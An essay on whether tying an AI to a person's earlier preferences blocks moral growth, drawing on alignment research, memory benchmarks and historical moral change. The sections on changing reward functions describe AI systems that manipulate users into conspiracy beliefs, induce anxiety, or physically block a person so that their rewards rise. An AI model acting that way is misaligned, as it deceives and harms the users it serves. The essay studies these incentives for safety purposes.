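# Does anchoring an AI to a person's earlier preferences freeze moral growth?

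## Why an AI might follow a person's earlier preferences

An AI that acts for a person usually follows her current wishes, so what she asks for today replaces what she asked for last year. An anchored AI instead keeps following the preferences she held at some earlier moment, even after they change. People make similar arrangements without AI, for example when they sign an advance directive about their medical care or put money into an irrevocable trust. The main reason to anchor an AI is to protect the person from anyone who tries to change what she wants. The main objection is that people's values sometimes change for the better, and an AI that ignored the change would keep acting on her earlier, mistaken values.

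An AI's principal is the person or group it acts for. The anchor is the set of earlier preferences that the AI keeps following after the principal's own have changed, and the anchor date is the moment those preferences are taken from. A fixed anchor is one that no later change of mind can revise.

### Persuasion as fragility

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) asked whether people could match any strategy that an AI with its own goals might use to gain lasting influence over the future. He discussed eleven ways they might fail to do so, including this danger, which he called "persuasion as fragility".

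The idea comes from a simpler worry about physical harm. An AI that serves people has to keep them alive, if only because they need time to work out what they want and tell the AI. A hostile AI doesn't need to keep them alive, so it could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Christiano attributes the helpful AI's weakness to the form of its goal. "Do what this human wants" is a simple goal only while the AI has access to the human, so an adversary can gain an advantage by threatening that person.

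If an AI's goal is whatever Paul wants (Christiano's example), an attacker can misdirect it by changing what Paul wants, without killing anyone or tampering with the AI. The AI then identifies Paul's new wishes correctly and carries them out well. An engineer who inspected it would find no fault, because nothing in it has malfunctioned. A more capable AI would only serve the planted wishes more efficiently.

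As a remedy, Christiano suggests that people could stop talking with one another except in very controlled settings. He doubts that they would accept this, because most people will fairly happily keep their distance from a physical danger, but cutting off contact with other humans is a much greater sacrifice. He also describes a related problem that he thinks matters more in the end, because it arises even before powerful AI exists. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. For example, it might be easier to convert people to a plain ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to something subtle. If so, heavy persuasion would shift a population towards the values that spread most easily, rather than producing changes that cancel out.

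Christiano's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large the danger is. That depends on how easily people can be swayed, which experiments on AI persuasion can test.

Anchoring leaves the person free to talk to anyone. It also makes it pointless to manipulate her after the anchor date for the sake of controlling her AI, since the AI does not act on what she has come to want. An attacker cannot change what she wanted on that date, though he could tamper with the record or manipulate her beforehand. Christiano does not propose an anchor in the post, but in the discussion underneath it he mentions, without taking a strong view, an AI that answers to "a hypothetical version of the user who is more secure". A person's earlier self is one candidate for that role, and it has the advantage of having existed.

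Another candidate is the person as she would be after careful thought. In the same discussion, Christiano distinguishes the preferences people state when asked from their preferences on reflection, and says he usually means the latter. Following these could help a manipulated person, who might see through the manipulation if she thought for long enough. But a commenter, riceissa, pointed out that the reflective self and the current self will disagree about many things, since that is the purpose of reflection, so the current user may well be unhappy with what the AI does. Christiano grants that any particular process of reflection could fail. The reflective self might turn out selfish, with values opposed to those of the person who began. And if reflection starts from values that somebody has already planted, it may refine them instead of removing them, in which case the AI's designer must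 again choose a date from which to take the person's values.

### Value capture and moral growth

Value capture occurs when an outside influence changes a person's values by bypassing her judgement and serves ends other than her own. A sect captures a recruit's values when it wears him down with isolation and lack of sleep until he adopts its creed. A system does the same when it learns which anxieties move a particular user and exploits them for a sponsor's benefit.

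The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the same term more narrowly. He describes a person with rich and subtle values who enters a setting that supplies simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and who lets these take over her reasoning. For example, she buys a step counter for her health and ends up caring about the step count. Nobody has to intend this, and she may have welcomed the number for its clarity. The sect's recruit is a different case, since his new creed can be as elaborate as his old convictions. The broad sense is the relevant one for anchoring, because an attacker doesn't need metrics to steer somebody's AI.

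Moral growth is a change in a person's values that corrects a moral mistake. People often dispute whether a given change counts as growth. If a slaveholder came to see slavery as wrong, people today would readily call the change growth, but many of his neighbours would have called it corruption.

A change in someone's values can be both capture and growth, or neither. Whether it is capture depends on how it came about and whom it served, while whether it is growth depends on whether the new view is better than the old one. A manipulator could, for reasons of his own, push somebody into a view that happens to be right, and an honest and thoughtful person can reason her way into a worse one. A third notion, legitimate value change, is therefore useful. It covers changes reached by a process that respects the person's own judgement, whatever their content.

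Christiano similarly puts weight on process. He endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation, and feels more sympathy for future people shaped by them. But if a brute-force search found an argument that convinced someone to maximize the complexity of the future, he would not conclude that all was well just because it had convinced them.

### A woman at 30 and at 45

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has an AI that manages her money and much of her correspondence. She has settled convictions and has watched persuasive people talk her friends out of theirs. She tells the AI to hold her to her present values, whatever she may say later. At 45, she tells it to give half her wealth to a cause she despised at 30.

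Two histories could lie behind the instruction. In one, she spent the years reading, arguing with people who disagreed with her, and meeting some of the people the cause is meant to help, and she slowly concluded that she had been wrong. In the other, people who wanted the money used a persuasive system to influence her for years. It learned what frightened and flattered her, and chose what she saw accordingly. In both histories, she says the same thing at 45 with equal sincerity, and she gives the same reasons if asked, because a competent persuader would have supplied good reasons along with the conclusion.

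An AI that follows her current wishes makes the gift in both histories. In the first, this is what she would hope for, but in the second, it gives half her wealth to the people who manipulated her. An AI with a fixed anchor to her preferences at 30 refuses in both, which protects her from the persuasive system but also keeps her from acting on her own thinking. Neither rule takes into account how she came to hold her view, which is the only difference between the histories. Even the first history shows only that the change was her own, not that she is right at 45.

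The objection to anchoring is that many changes of view that people now count as moral progress would have looked, on the anchor date, like departures from what the person cared about. An AI anchored to a slaveholder's convictions would have gone on helping him hold slaves after he had come to abhor slavery. The same mechanism would preserve a prejudice that a person had outgrown, an addict's ranking of the drug above everything else, or a plan based on ignorance. By the same reasoning, if everybody had such an AI, a society could keep acting on its old mistakes long after its members had stopped believing in them. Christiano shares some of this intuition. His sense of being "more right" than earlier generations leaves him very open to the possibility that later ones will be more right still, and he worries perhaps ten times less about ordinary change between generations than about other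 kinds of drift in values.

### What current assistants do by default

The published rules for today's leading assistants give the most weight to the user's present decision, within limits that the developer sets. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's post announcing the October 2026 revision of its rules, the Model Spec, asks for models that understand human intentions and values well enough to use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from OpenAI, which writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, to the developers who build applications, and then to the users who direct the model's work.

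In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to anchoring. OpenAI says there that the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately. If she is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that she might regret it. But it may not treat its forecast of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", as well as one that follows instructions only literally or plays for immediate approval. Mowshowitz puts it more bluntly, saying that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them.

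That rule stops a model from acting on what it predicts a user will want in the future, whereas an anchor ties it to what the user wanted in the past. OpenAI's stated reason for the rule, that the model would substitute its own judgement for the user's, does not fully apply to an anchor. The woman gave her instruction explicitly at 30, so an AI that followed it would be acting on her judgement and not guessing.

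In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, writing mainly for Claude itself. They use "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, namely Anthropic, the businesses and developers that build on its models, and users. They say Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters within her own life, while voicing any concerns. It should also consider her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. A person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Askell and colleagues caution Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and suggest asking when a request is ambiguous.

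Both sets of rules would lead an assistant to treat the woman at 45 in roughly the same way. It could remind her of what she said at 30, ask what had changed, and explain the consequences of giving away half her wealth. If she still wanted to go ahead, it would have little ground for refusing. It also would not judge the merits of the cause for itself. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It said that a company that trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of the social good would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

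These rules guard against outsiders who try to give the AI orders. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat them as information, not commands. This safeguard depends on where an instruction came from, so it does not help against an everyday version of Christiano's attack, in which the sender of the email persuades the user. The instruction then comes from the user herself, with all the authority that the rules give her.

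The issue hardly arises for an assistant that answers one question and keeps no memory, because it has no record of earlier preferences that could conflict with the person's present ones. But the issue is becoming more relevant. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as increasingly working with more autonomy on long tasks with many steps. Newsroom America reports that the revised Model Spec has a new section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a person's intentions and preferences. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to that history but not let it override the details of a request, which again favours the person's present preferences.

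An agent that serves one person for fifteen years will accumulate a detailed record of what she used to care about, but a persuader will have had the same fifteen years to influence her. The agent may also have standing authority over her money, so a conflict between that record and her latest instruction ends in a transfer or a refusal. The persuader could be the agent itself. Askell and colleagues note how easy it is to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, and if the agent nudged her a little every day, her current wishes would become very easy for it to satisfy.

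## How a fixed anchor works and how it locks preferences in

### Two readings of "do what she wants"

Suppose a man asks his assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant every year on her birthday. He may mean the Italian place she loves now, in which case the assistant should keep booking it even if her taste changes. Or he may mean whichever restaurant she likes best each year. Philosophers call the first reading, which picks out a particular restaurant, *de re*, and the second, which picks out whichever restaurant fits the description at the time, *de dicto*.

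"Do what she wants" is ambiguous in the same way. Some writers on AI alignment therefore distinguish static alignment, in which an AI keeps pursuing what people wanted when its developers trained it, from dynamic alignment, in which its aims change as people's wants do. A fixed anchor is static alignment for a single principal. If people came to count the suffering of other species as harm, only a dynamically aligned AI would widen its idea of harm to match.

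Dynamic alignment leaves later people free to decide for themselves, but it is harder to carry out. The AI has to keep finding out what the person wants, perhaps by reading her messages or watching what she does, which reduces her privacy somewhat. It also has to choose between conflicting wants. For example, she might resolve on New Year's Day to exercise daily, but late one night ten days later want to go to bed instead.

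Either kind of AI might also have a reason to influence what the person wants. A dynamically aligned AI does better if her wants become easier to satisfy. A statically aligned AI may do better if her wants never change, so it could gain by withholding information that would change her mind.

### A model in which the reward function changes

A Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, makes these incentives precise. At each step, an AI observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward. It aims to maximize its total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon H. The reward comes from a function that represents what the person wants, and this function never changes.

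*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change. She has a cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else in her that affects how she rates the AI's actions. Each action can alter θ as well as the outside world. The reward function for a given θ is whatever the best available technique for learning preferences would report if applied to her in that state, so it need not represent her true good.

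Write R(θ; s, a, s′) for the reward that a person in state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The AI's designer now has to decide whose scores count at each step t, from 0 to H − 1. The real-time objective uses the person as she is at that step:

Σₜ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The initial-reward objective uses the person as she was at the start, all the way through:

Σₜ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

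The two formulas differ only in the subscript on θ. The initial-reward objective is a fixed anchor, with step 0 as the anchor date.

A recommender system that learns to maximize clicks over time uses something like the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. A developer who first learns a model of someone's preferences and then trains an AI against that model uses something like the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose developer records a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them. They compare eight objectives in all, including milder ones that leave some room for change.

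### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example concerns a man called Bob, who can be in one of two cognitive states. Natural Bob wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories, and influenced Bob believes them. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy material, which puts him in the influenced state, or leave him alone, which puts him in the natural state. The rewards are as follows:

| The AI's action | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
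|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | +10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy material | −100 | +100 |

If an AI with the real-time objective starts with natural Bob, it loses 100 points the first time it influences him, because natural Bob does the scoring. It gains 100 points each later time, because influenced Bob is then the one scoring. Constant influence over H steps therefore earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2) points, while leaving him alone earns 10H. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three, they are 100 and 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90 points, so an AI that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

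Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after entering the second. If her average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average she could have had without it, an AI with the real-time objective and a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

Anchoring the AI to natural Bob's preferences prevents this. Every attempt to influence Bob now scores −100, no matter how much influenced Bob would have enjoyed the result, so the AI never starts influencing him.

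But if the anchor date falls after Bob has become a believer, the same formula works against him. Influenced Bob gives +100 to each dose of conspiracy material and −100 to each step without one, so the AI keeps supplying the material. Suppose Bob recovers anyway, perhaps because a friend talks him out of his beliefs. He would now score the next dose at −100, but the AI does not count his present scores in its total. The AI shows him more material, he relapses, and the total rises by another 100.

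Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Whether the anchor protects Bob or traps him depends only on its date, since his rewards and the AI's objective are the same in both cases. In the case of the woman who anchors her AI at 30, if a persuader had changed her preferences at 29, the AI would defend those changes for the rest of her life.

Asking Bob again from time to time and moving the anchor to his latest answer doesn't solve the problem, because influenced Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is. Suppose the AI asks him every December. If he recovers in March, the AI will have pushed him back by its next action, and he will be a believer again when it asks in December.

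Carroll and colleagues also work out the extreme version, an AI that makes a new plan at every step from the preferences the person has at that moment. It leaves Bob alone while he has his natural preferences, but keeps influencing him once he has been influenced. This improves on a fixed anchor in one respect, because if Bob recovers, the AI adopts his new preferences at once and stops. But until then it still works against his recovery. Frequent re-asking also weakens the defence against outsiders, since someone who changes Bob's preferences only has to wait until the AI next asks about them.

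One could object that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer, because he gets 100 points a step instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues reply that this adds together the scores of two different selves as if they were on the same scale, which philosophers dispute. Letting natural Bob make his −100 more negative for longer horizons doesn't help either, because influenced Bob could then raise his own figure, and neither would ever have reason to stop. An anchor avoids the comparison by using only one self's preferences, but that doesn't show that it uses the right self's.

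Carroll and colleagues also describe a happier case with exactly the same rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once a nudge has got her moving, she feels energized and wants more of them, even for times when she will be tired again. An AI anchored to tired Diana leaves her on the couch for the same reason that it protects natural Bob. Many people would want it to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, though some would defend her right not to be bothered. No rule that uses only the rewards can treat the two cases differently, so the designer also needs a view about which influence is legitimate.

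### When serving the old preference changes the person

An AI that ignores a person's later preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left to himself, he never starts. His AI could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he will come to dislike that life.

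An AI anchored to ambitious Derek gets him to take up poetry and then encourages him to continue for as long as it runs. The later Derek scores each step at −10, so a hundred steps would total −1,000 by his own standard, and the AI would count none of this. The total could be much worse, since it is easy to construct cases in which the later person is arbitrarily unhappy.

The real-time objective, which turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, leaves Derek alone. Re-asking also helps Derek, because an AI that plans from his current preferences stops encouraging him once he dislikes the life. Derek regrets his change, but Bob, once influenced, does not. Re-asking can therefore help people who are unhappy with how they have changed, but it would fail against a competent manipulator, which would make sure they were content.

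Derek's unhappiness is a side effect of the life he once wanted, and the AI gains nothing from it. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is less plausible, the AI reaches its goal by changing the person's target. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI anchored to his wish for two can fulfil it by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but his score by the new standard is −5, because he now worries about dehydration and still falls short of his target.

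An anchor can also give an AI a reason to keep someone away from experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooperative cooking game in which a human player enjoys delivering finished dishes and doesn't care about putting onions in pots. Doing a task makes him like it more, so adding a single onion would give him some interest in that task. He might then prefer a way of playing that he would originally have liked less. A robot anchored to his original preferences has an incentive to block his way to the pot, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score. Moral growth is closely similar, since people often change their minds by doing something new or meeting someone they had avoided.

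An anchor does not remove the AI's incentive to influence a person. The AI no longer gains by making her easier to please, but it may still gain by changing her when that helps achieve what she used to want, or by preventing her from changing at all. These examples are small, use invented numbers, and assume that the designer knows every reward function exactly. They show that such failures can happen, but not how common they would be.

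### Finding the user before the AI ran

The examples also assume that the AI has a correct record of the earlier preferences. In practice, it has to learn them from somebody, and it could learn them badly. It could also tamper with the source, for instance by altering the ratings it learns from or manipulating the person who gives them. PreDCA and QACI are theoretical designs that try to prevent such tampering by taking the user's values from a time before the AI was running.

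PreDCA removes the channel through which the user reports her preferences. Instead, the AI builds a model of the whole world, including the past, and searches it for the person who created the AI. It treats agents as programs and tests counterfactuals to identify which ones exist. For example, if a robot would have moved left had a program output 0 and right had it output 1, then that program is running in the world.

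After identifying its user, the AI looks for the goal that best explains what she did before the AI existed, penalizing complicated explanations. If she took an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a mixed basket, "pick red things" is a better explanation than a list of those four items. The AI then pursues the goal it inferred.

The AI cannot change how the user behaved in the past, so it cannot make its task easier by manipulating her. As with any anchor, other people cannot redirect the AI by changing her mind later, but they could destroy evidence about the past or plant false evidence. Supporters of the design reply that a sufficiently capable AI would reconstruct what happened from the traces such tampering leaves, but it is unclear whether enough traces would always survive.

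An AI built on PreDCA might conclude that it is in somebody's simulation and so identify the wrong person as its user. Unlike the ideal design, any real program would also have to use shortcuts to search for good plans. Unwanted goals could arise within that search, and PreDCA depends on further theory to rule them out.

QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals) uses a single day instead of the user's whole past. The AI sends her a large file of random text. She thinks about it for a day and sends back an answer, and then the rest of the AI starts to run. From then on, its goal depends on what she would have answered if the file had contained a question instead.

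The designer can link many of these imagined days. The first file might contain a request for a mathematical statement of human values, and each later file would contain the previous answer and a request that she improve it. The chain ends when an answer begins with an agreed phrase that marks it as final.

As in PreDCA, the AI cannot influence the user whose answers matter, because the day she gave them is already past. But QACI fixes her judgement rather than a list of her preferences, so she can keep thinking for as many imagined days as she needs and might reason her way out of a prejudice. Every imagined day still starts with her as she was on that same morning, so the chain, like any reflection, may only refine a belief that somebody had already planted in her. Both designs make an anchor harder to tamper with, but its date matters as much as it did for Bob.

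### Assistants that act on outdated preferences

Today's assistants have no deliberate anchor, but their memories can have a similar effect. According to *PersistBench* (2026), many deployed assistants store short statements about the user and add all of them to the model's instructions in each new session. If nothing revises a statement, the model keeps receiving it even after it stops being true.

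People often reveal a change without announcing it. In one example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says that he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. The second remark should affect how an assistant plans his commute, even though it doesn't contradict the first. Chao and colleagues built 400 such scenarios. For each one, they asked models whether the old fact still held, asked for help in a way that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. The best model was right 55.2% of the time, and models often accepted the false assumption.

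*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models and memory systems handle changes in a user's tastes as well as changes in facts. For example, a user who has grown bored with Christopher Nolan's films should get a different recommendation. The score rewards the use of valid memories and penalizes the use of obsolete ones. The four language models and six memory systems often reused obsolete memories, and the memory systems did only slightly better than the plain models.

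*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement, using 360 simulated users over six months of conversation. One user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice without saying so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

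If the models' errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies, 25% would match the old preference. The average across 25 models was 29.2%, and every model was above 25%. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The models therefore did favor old preferences in this test, but only modestly. The best model reached only 52.8% accuracy, and ten did worse than random guessing. This was largely because Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five models, including some of the 25, got wrong without seeing the history. The models also did badly on unchanged preferences, which means that much of their difficulty had nothing to do with change.

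Li and colleagues then gave 200 of the questions to two newer models, with only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could use a change that the user stated but often missed one that she only implied, whereas an AI with a fixed anchor would disregard both.

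To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, once before the event and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may only reflect inconsistent survey answers, but it suggests an anchor on everyday preferences could start to go out of date within weeks. The survey covered matters such as food, daily rhythms and attitudes to risk, so it did not measure how quickly moral convictions change.

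### The Lock-in Hypothesis

A faulty memory affects one user at a time, but Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether AI could entrench the views of a whole population. Lock-in here means that one set of ideas becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade. They are concerned with AI that keeps learning from its users, so even dynamic alignment may not prevent lock-in. A language model learns what people believe and repeats it back to them. People take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the model learns from their increased confidence.

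In one mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes fresh measurements and hears an estimate from the AI, which combines everybody's beliefs. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 equals the weight given to one's own belief. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability that they all converge on it is zero, because people count their own earlier opinions repeatedly and these outweigh the new measurements.

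With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough. For one woman and her personal AI, N is 2, so at least one of the two weights must be greater than 1. A fixed anchor would break the loop because the AI would stop learning from people's later views, but the AI could keep repeating the views they held on the anchor date. The model also concerns a quantity that has a correct answer, and it is less clear how it applies to people's values.

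Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, each run by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and repeatedly consulted an authority that they took to be an expert. The authority was the same language model, and it formed its view from theirs. On all four questions, the group ended up at around 0.1 or 0.9 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1. On one question, the average moved from near 0.5 to near 0.9. The loop thus drew the group away from its original opinions to an extreme, where it stayed. Unlike people in the real world, the agents received no new evidence during the simulation.

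For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of about a year of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another site. From 837,989 conversations, they extracted the concepts users mentioned and focused on the 2.5% of these most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The site switched to a newer version of a model on three dates that they could test, and on their main measure the trend turned downward each time.

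Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors. All six of their analyses pointed to a loss of variety after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The measure tracks what people bring up with a chatbot, which can change even if their values don't. For example, a new version might have been better at some tasks, so more people used it for the same things.

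## The argument from past moral progress

Locking in a person's views does harm only if the views would otherwise have improved. The best-known objection to fixed anchors appeals to history to show that they would have. It has four premises:

1. Some past changes of view, such as those on slavery and homosexuality, were improvements.
2. The people who changed would earlier have rejected the views they came to hold.
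3. An AI anchored to their earlier selves would have worked against the change.
4. The improvement would not have come about by another route.

If all four premises are true, fixed anchors would have blocked real moral growth in the past, and people today have little reason to think their values are the first that need no correction. Writers often leave premise 4 unstated, but without it, an anchored AI might merely have kept values that lost out, without those values being wrong.

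A few people left detailed accounts of how they changed their minds, so the premises can be checked against their lives. In each case below, suppose the man had an AI agent handling his money and correspondence.

### John Newton, anchored in 1750

John Newton (1725–1807), who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", spent nine years in and around the slave trade. He went back to it as a ship's mate soon after converting to Christianity in 1748, became a captain in 1750, and made three voyages. In 1754 he was about to sail on a fourth when a sudden illness forced him to give up the command.

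In his 1788 pamphlet *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, Newton called the trade cruel, oppressive and destructive. He wrote that he had never had a scruple about it at the time, and that no friend had ever suggested one to him. He had given the same account in his 1764 autobiography, long before he campaigned against the trade. This makes the later account more credible, since by 1788 he was looking back more than thirty years and, being repentant, had a motive to plead ignorance. In a passage from the autobiography that Bible Teaching Program reproduces in modernised English, he says he was satisfied with slave trading as the work Providence had marked out for him, though the chains and shackles sometimes shocked him.

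Rouse notes in *John Newton (1725–1807)* that the autobiography went through many editions without drawing any criticism on this point. She writes that Newton, later a clergyman, befriended Moravians who worked among slaves in the West Indies, and in 1772 welcomed a former slave, James Gronniosaw, to his parish. In 1785 he advised the young politician William Wilberforce to stay in Parliament, where Wilberforce later led the campaign against the slave trade. When Newton's pamphlet appeared, the abolition committee bought every unsold copy, ordered 3,000 more, and sent one to each member of both Houses.

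An AI anchored to Newton's preferences of 1750 would have kept his money in slaving ventures, where he did in fact leave some of it after 1754. It would have made no difference to his career at sea, which ended because of illness rather than conscience. In 1788 it would have refused to help with the pamphlet, because in 1750 he thought the trade lawful and made his living from it. If it had charge of his papers, it might also have withheld one of his most telling figures from Parliament. That figure came from a journal he had kept as mate, which recorded that 62 of 218 captives died on the passage to South Carolina.

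### Benjamin Franklin, anchored in 1751

Benjamin Franklin changed his mind more slowly, and not steadily in one direction. The historian William Juhnke writes in *Benjamin Franklin's View of the Negro and Slavery* that the young Franklin sold slaves for other owners, bought some as an investment, and advertised them in his newspaper as late as 1743. He also kept slaves in his household. During the same years he printed two antislavery books for Quaker authors, probably in part for the money. In his 1751 essay on population, he opposed slavery on the grounds that slaves cost more than British workmen and would hold down the number of white colonists. He also wrote that almost every slave was a thief by nature.

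In 1757 a British charity, the Associates of Dr Bray, asked Franklin to help it set up schools for Black children. He visited one in Philadelphia in 1763 and reported in a letter that the pupils learned as quickly and remembered as well as white children. He ended the letter by saying he would not try to justify his earlier prejudices or account for them (quoted in Liberty Fund's *Benjamin Franklin and Slavery, Part Two*, 2023). In the 1769 edition of his essay, he blamed theft by slaves on slavery instead of on their nature. He became president of Pennsylvania's abolition society in 1787. Three years later, in *Petition from the Pennsylvania Society for the Abolition of Slavery*, he urged Congress to discourage every kind of traffic in human beings.

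An AI anchored to Benjamin Franklin's preferences in 1751 would have helped with some later antislavery efforts, for reasons an abolitionist would have disliked. Franklin already wanted fewer Africans brought to America, so the AI could have lobbied for the higher import duty that Pennsylvania imposed on slaves in 1773. But it would probably have refused to work on his 1789 plan to educate free Black people and find them jobs.

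The school visit complicates the objection. Suppose Franklin's AI had been anchored to his preferences in 1758, when he was already advising the charity. It would have had good reason to arrange the visit, because the visit served a project he cared about. The visit changed his mind, so the AI would have contributed to his moral growth, but it would have continued to act on his earlier views afterward.

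### Rob Portman, anchored in 1996

Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, dropped his opposition to same-sex marriage in March 2013. According to The Japan Times' *Senator's support of gay marriage puts him at odds with GOP voters* (2013), he had voted in 1996 for the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred federal recognition of such marriages, and in 1999 to stop gay couples in Washington, D.C., from adopting. This put him at odds with two-thirds of Republican voters and every other Republican in the Senate.

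Portman (2013) gave his reasons for changing his mind in a newspaper column, *Op-Ed column supplied to The Blade by Sen. Portman's office*. He had opposed same-sex marriage because of his religious tradition. Then, in 2011, his son Will told his parents that he was gay and that he hadn't chosen to be. Portman began to think about the issue as a father who wanted all three of his children to have the kind of marriage he had. He struggled to reconcile this with his faith, and in the end relied on what he saw as the Bible's overarching themes of love and compassion. He also gave conservative reasons, such as keeping government out of people's lives and strengthening families. He added that nine states had by then recognised same-sex marriage and that the national divorce rate had fallen over the previous decade.

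An AI anchored to Portman's 1996 views would have refused to draft that column and might have kept preparing speeches for the other side, but it could not have stopped him from voting as he liked. It also could not have consulted his earlier opinion on whether his own son should be able to marry a man, because in 1996 he had no reason to form one.

### Progress or drift

Not everyone accepts that these changes were improvements. A society's values might drift without getting better, and each generation would still see the changes that led to its own values as progress, because it judges them by those values.

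Opinion has moved in the same direction on war, slavery, women's suffrage, torture and much else, over centuries and in nearly every country, and the new views form a coherent outlook. The philosopher Michael Huemer concludes from the regularity of this pattern that there are objective moral truths and that people are gradually learning them.

Replying to Huemer in *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if people were learning moral truths, the pace of change should follow the pace at which they gain relevant experience or think hard about morality. They should also learn from one another across borders, so learning would not explain why nations differ so much at any one time. Finally, an ideal reasoner's estimate should follow a random walk, because anyone who can predict that she will think worse of slavery next year already has grounds to think worse of it today.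 A long, steady trend therefore looks unlike rational learning. Hanson prefers to explain the trend by wealth. Richer nations hold more of the values in question, nations acquire more of them as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values.

The random-walk point holds only if people reason almost perfectly, and Newton did not claim to have done so. "Custom, example, and interest, had blinded my eyes", he wrote in a passage that Rouse quotes. People who profit from overlooking something will accept the evidence for it late and gradually, which would produce a steady trend. Wealth might also help people learn, since a rich society can better afford to admit that one of its industries is wrong. So Hanson's evidence weakens Huemer's inference but does not show that people learned nothing.

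The philosopher Nathan Cofnas explains the trend differently. He argues that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and that prosperous, peaceful societies make it easier to empathise with others. He doubts that empathy leads people to moral truth, because evolution shaped it. Arguments of this type remove a reason for holding a belief without showing that the belief is false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a pill that makes someone believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Once she learns about the pill, she should stop trusting the belief, though it may still be true.

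These doubts apply equally to the values on the anchor date. Even if sympathy made Newton an abolitionist without tracking any moral truth, custom and profit had made him content as a captain. In *Your conscience is not a moral oracle*, Hanson treats modern moral change as largely cultural drift, but he does not recommend a return to earlier convictions. Each of his three remedies would rely much less on people's consciences and much more on market estimates of a society's future success. By that standard, an AI anchored to Newton's conscience in 1750 would be no better than one that followed his conscience in 1788.

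A more modest defence of premise 1 needs no theory of moral truth. The captives on Newton's ships would have been better off free, and they knew it at the time. Newton believed that they were always planning revolts. Some white colonists had also condemned slavery by then, including writers whose books Franklin printed. People were therefore already judging the trade by today's standard before either man's anchor date.

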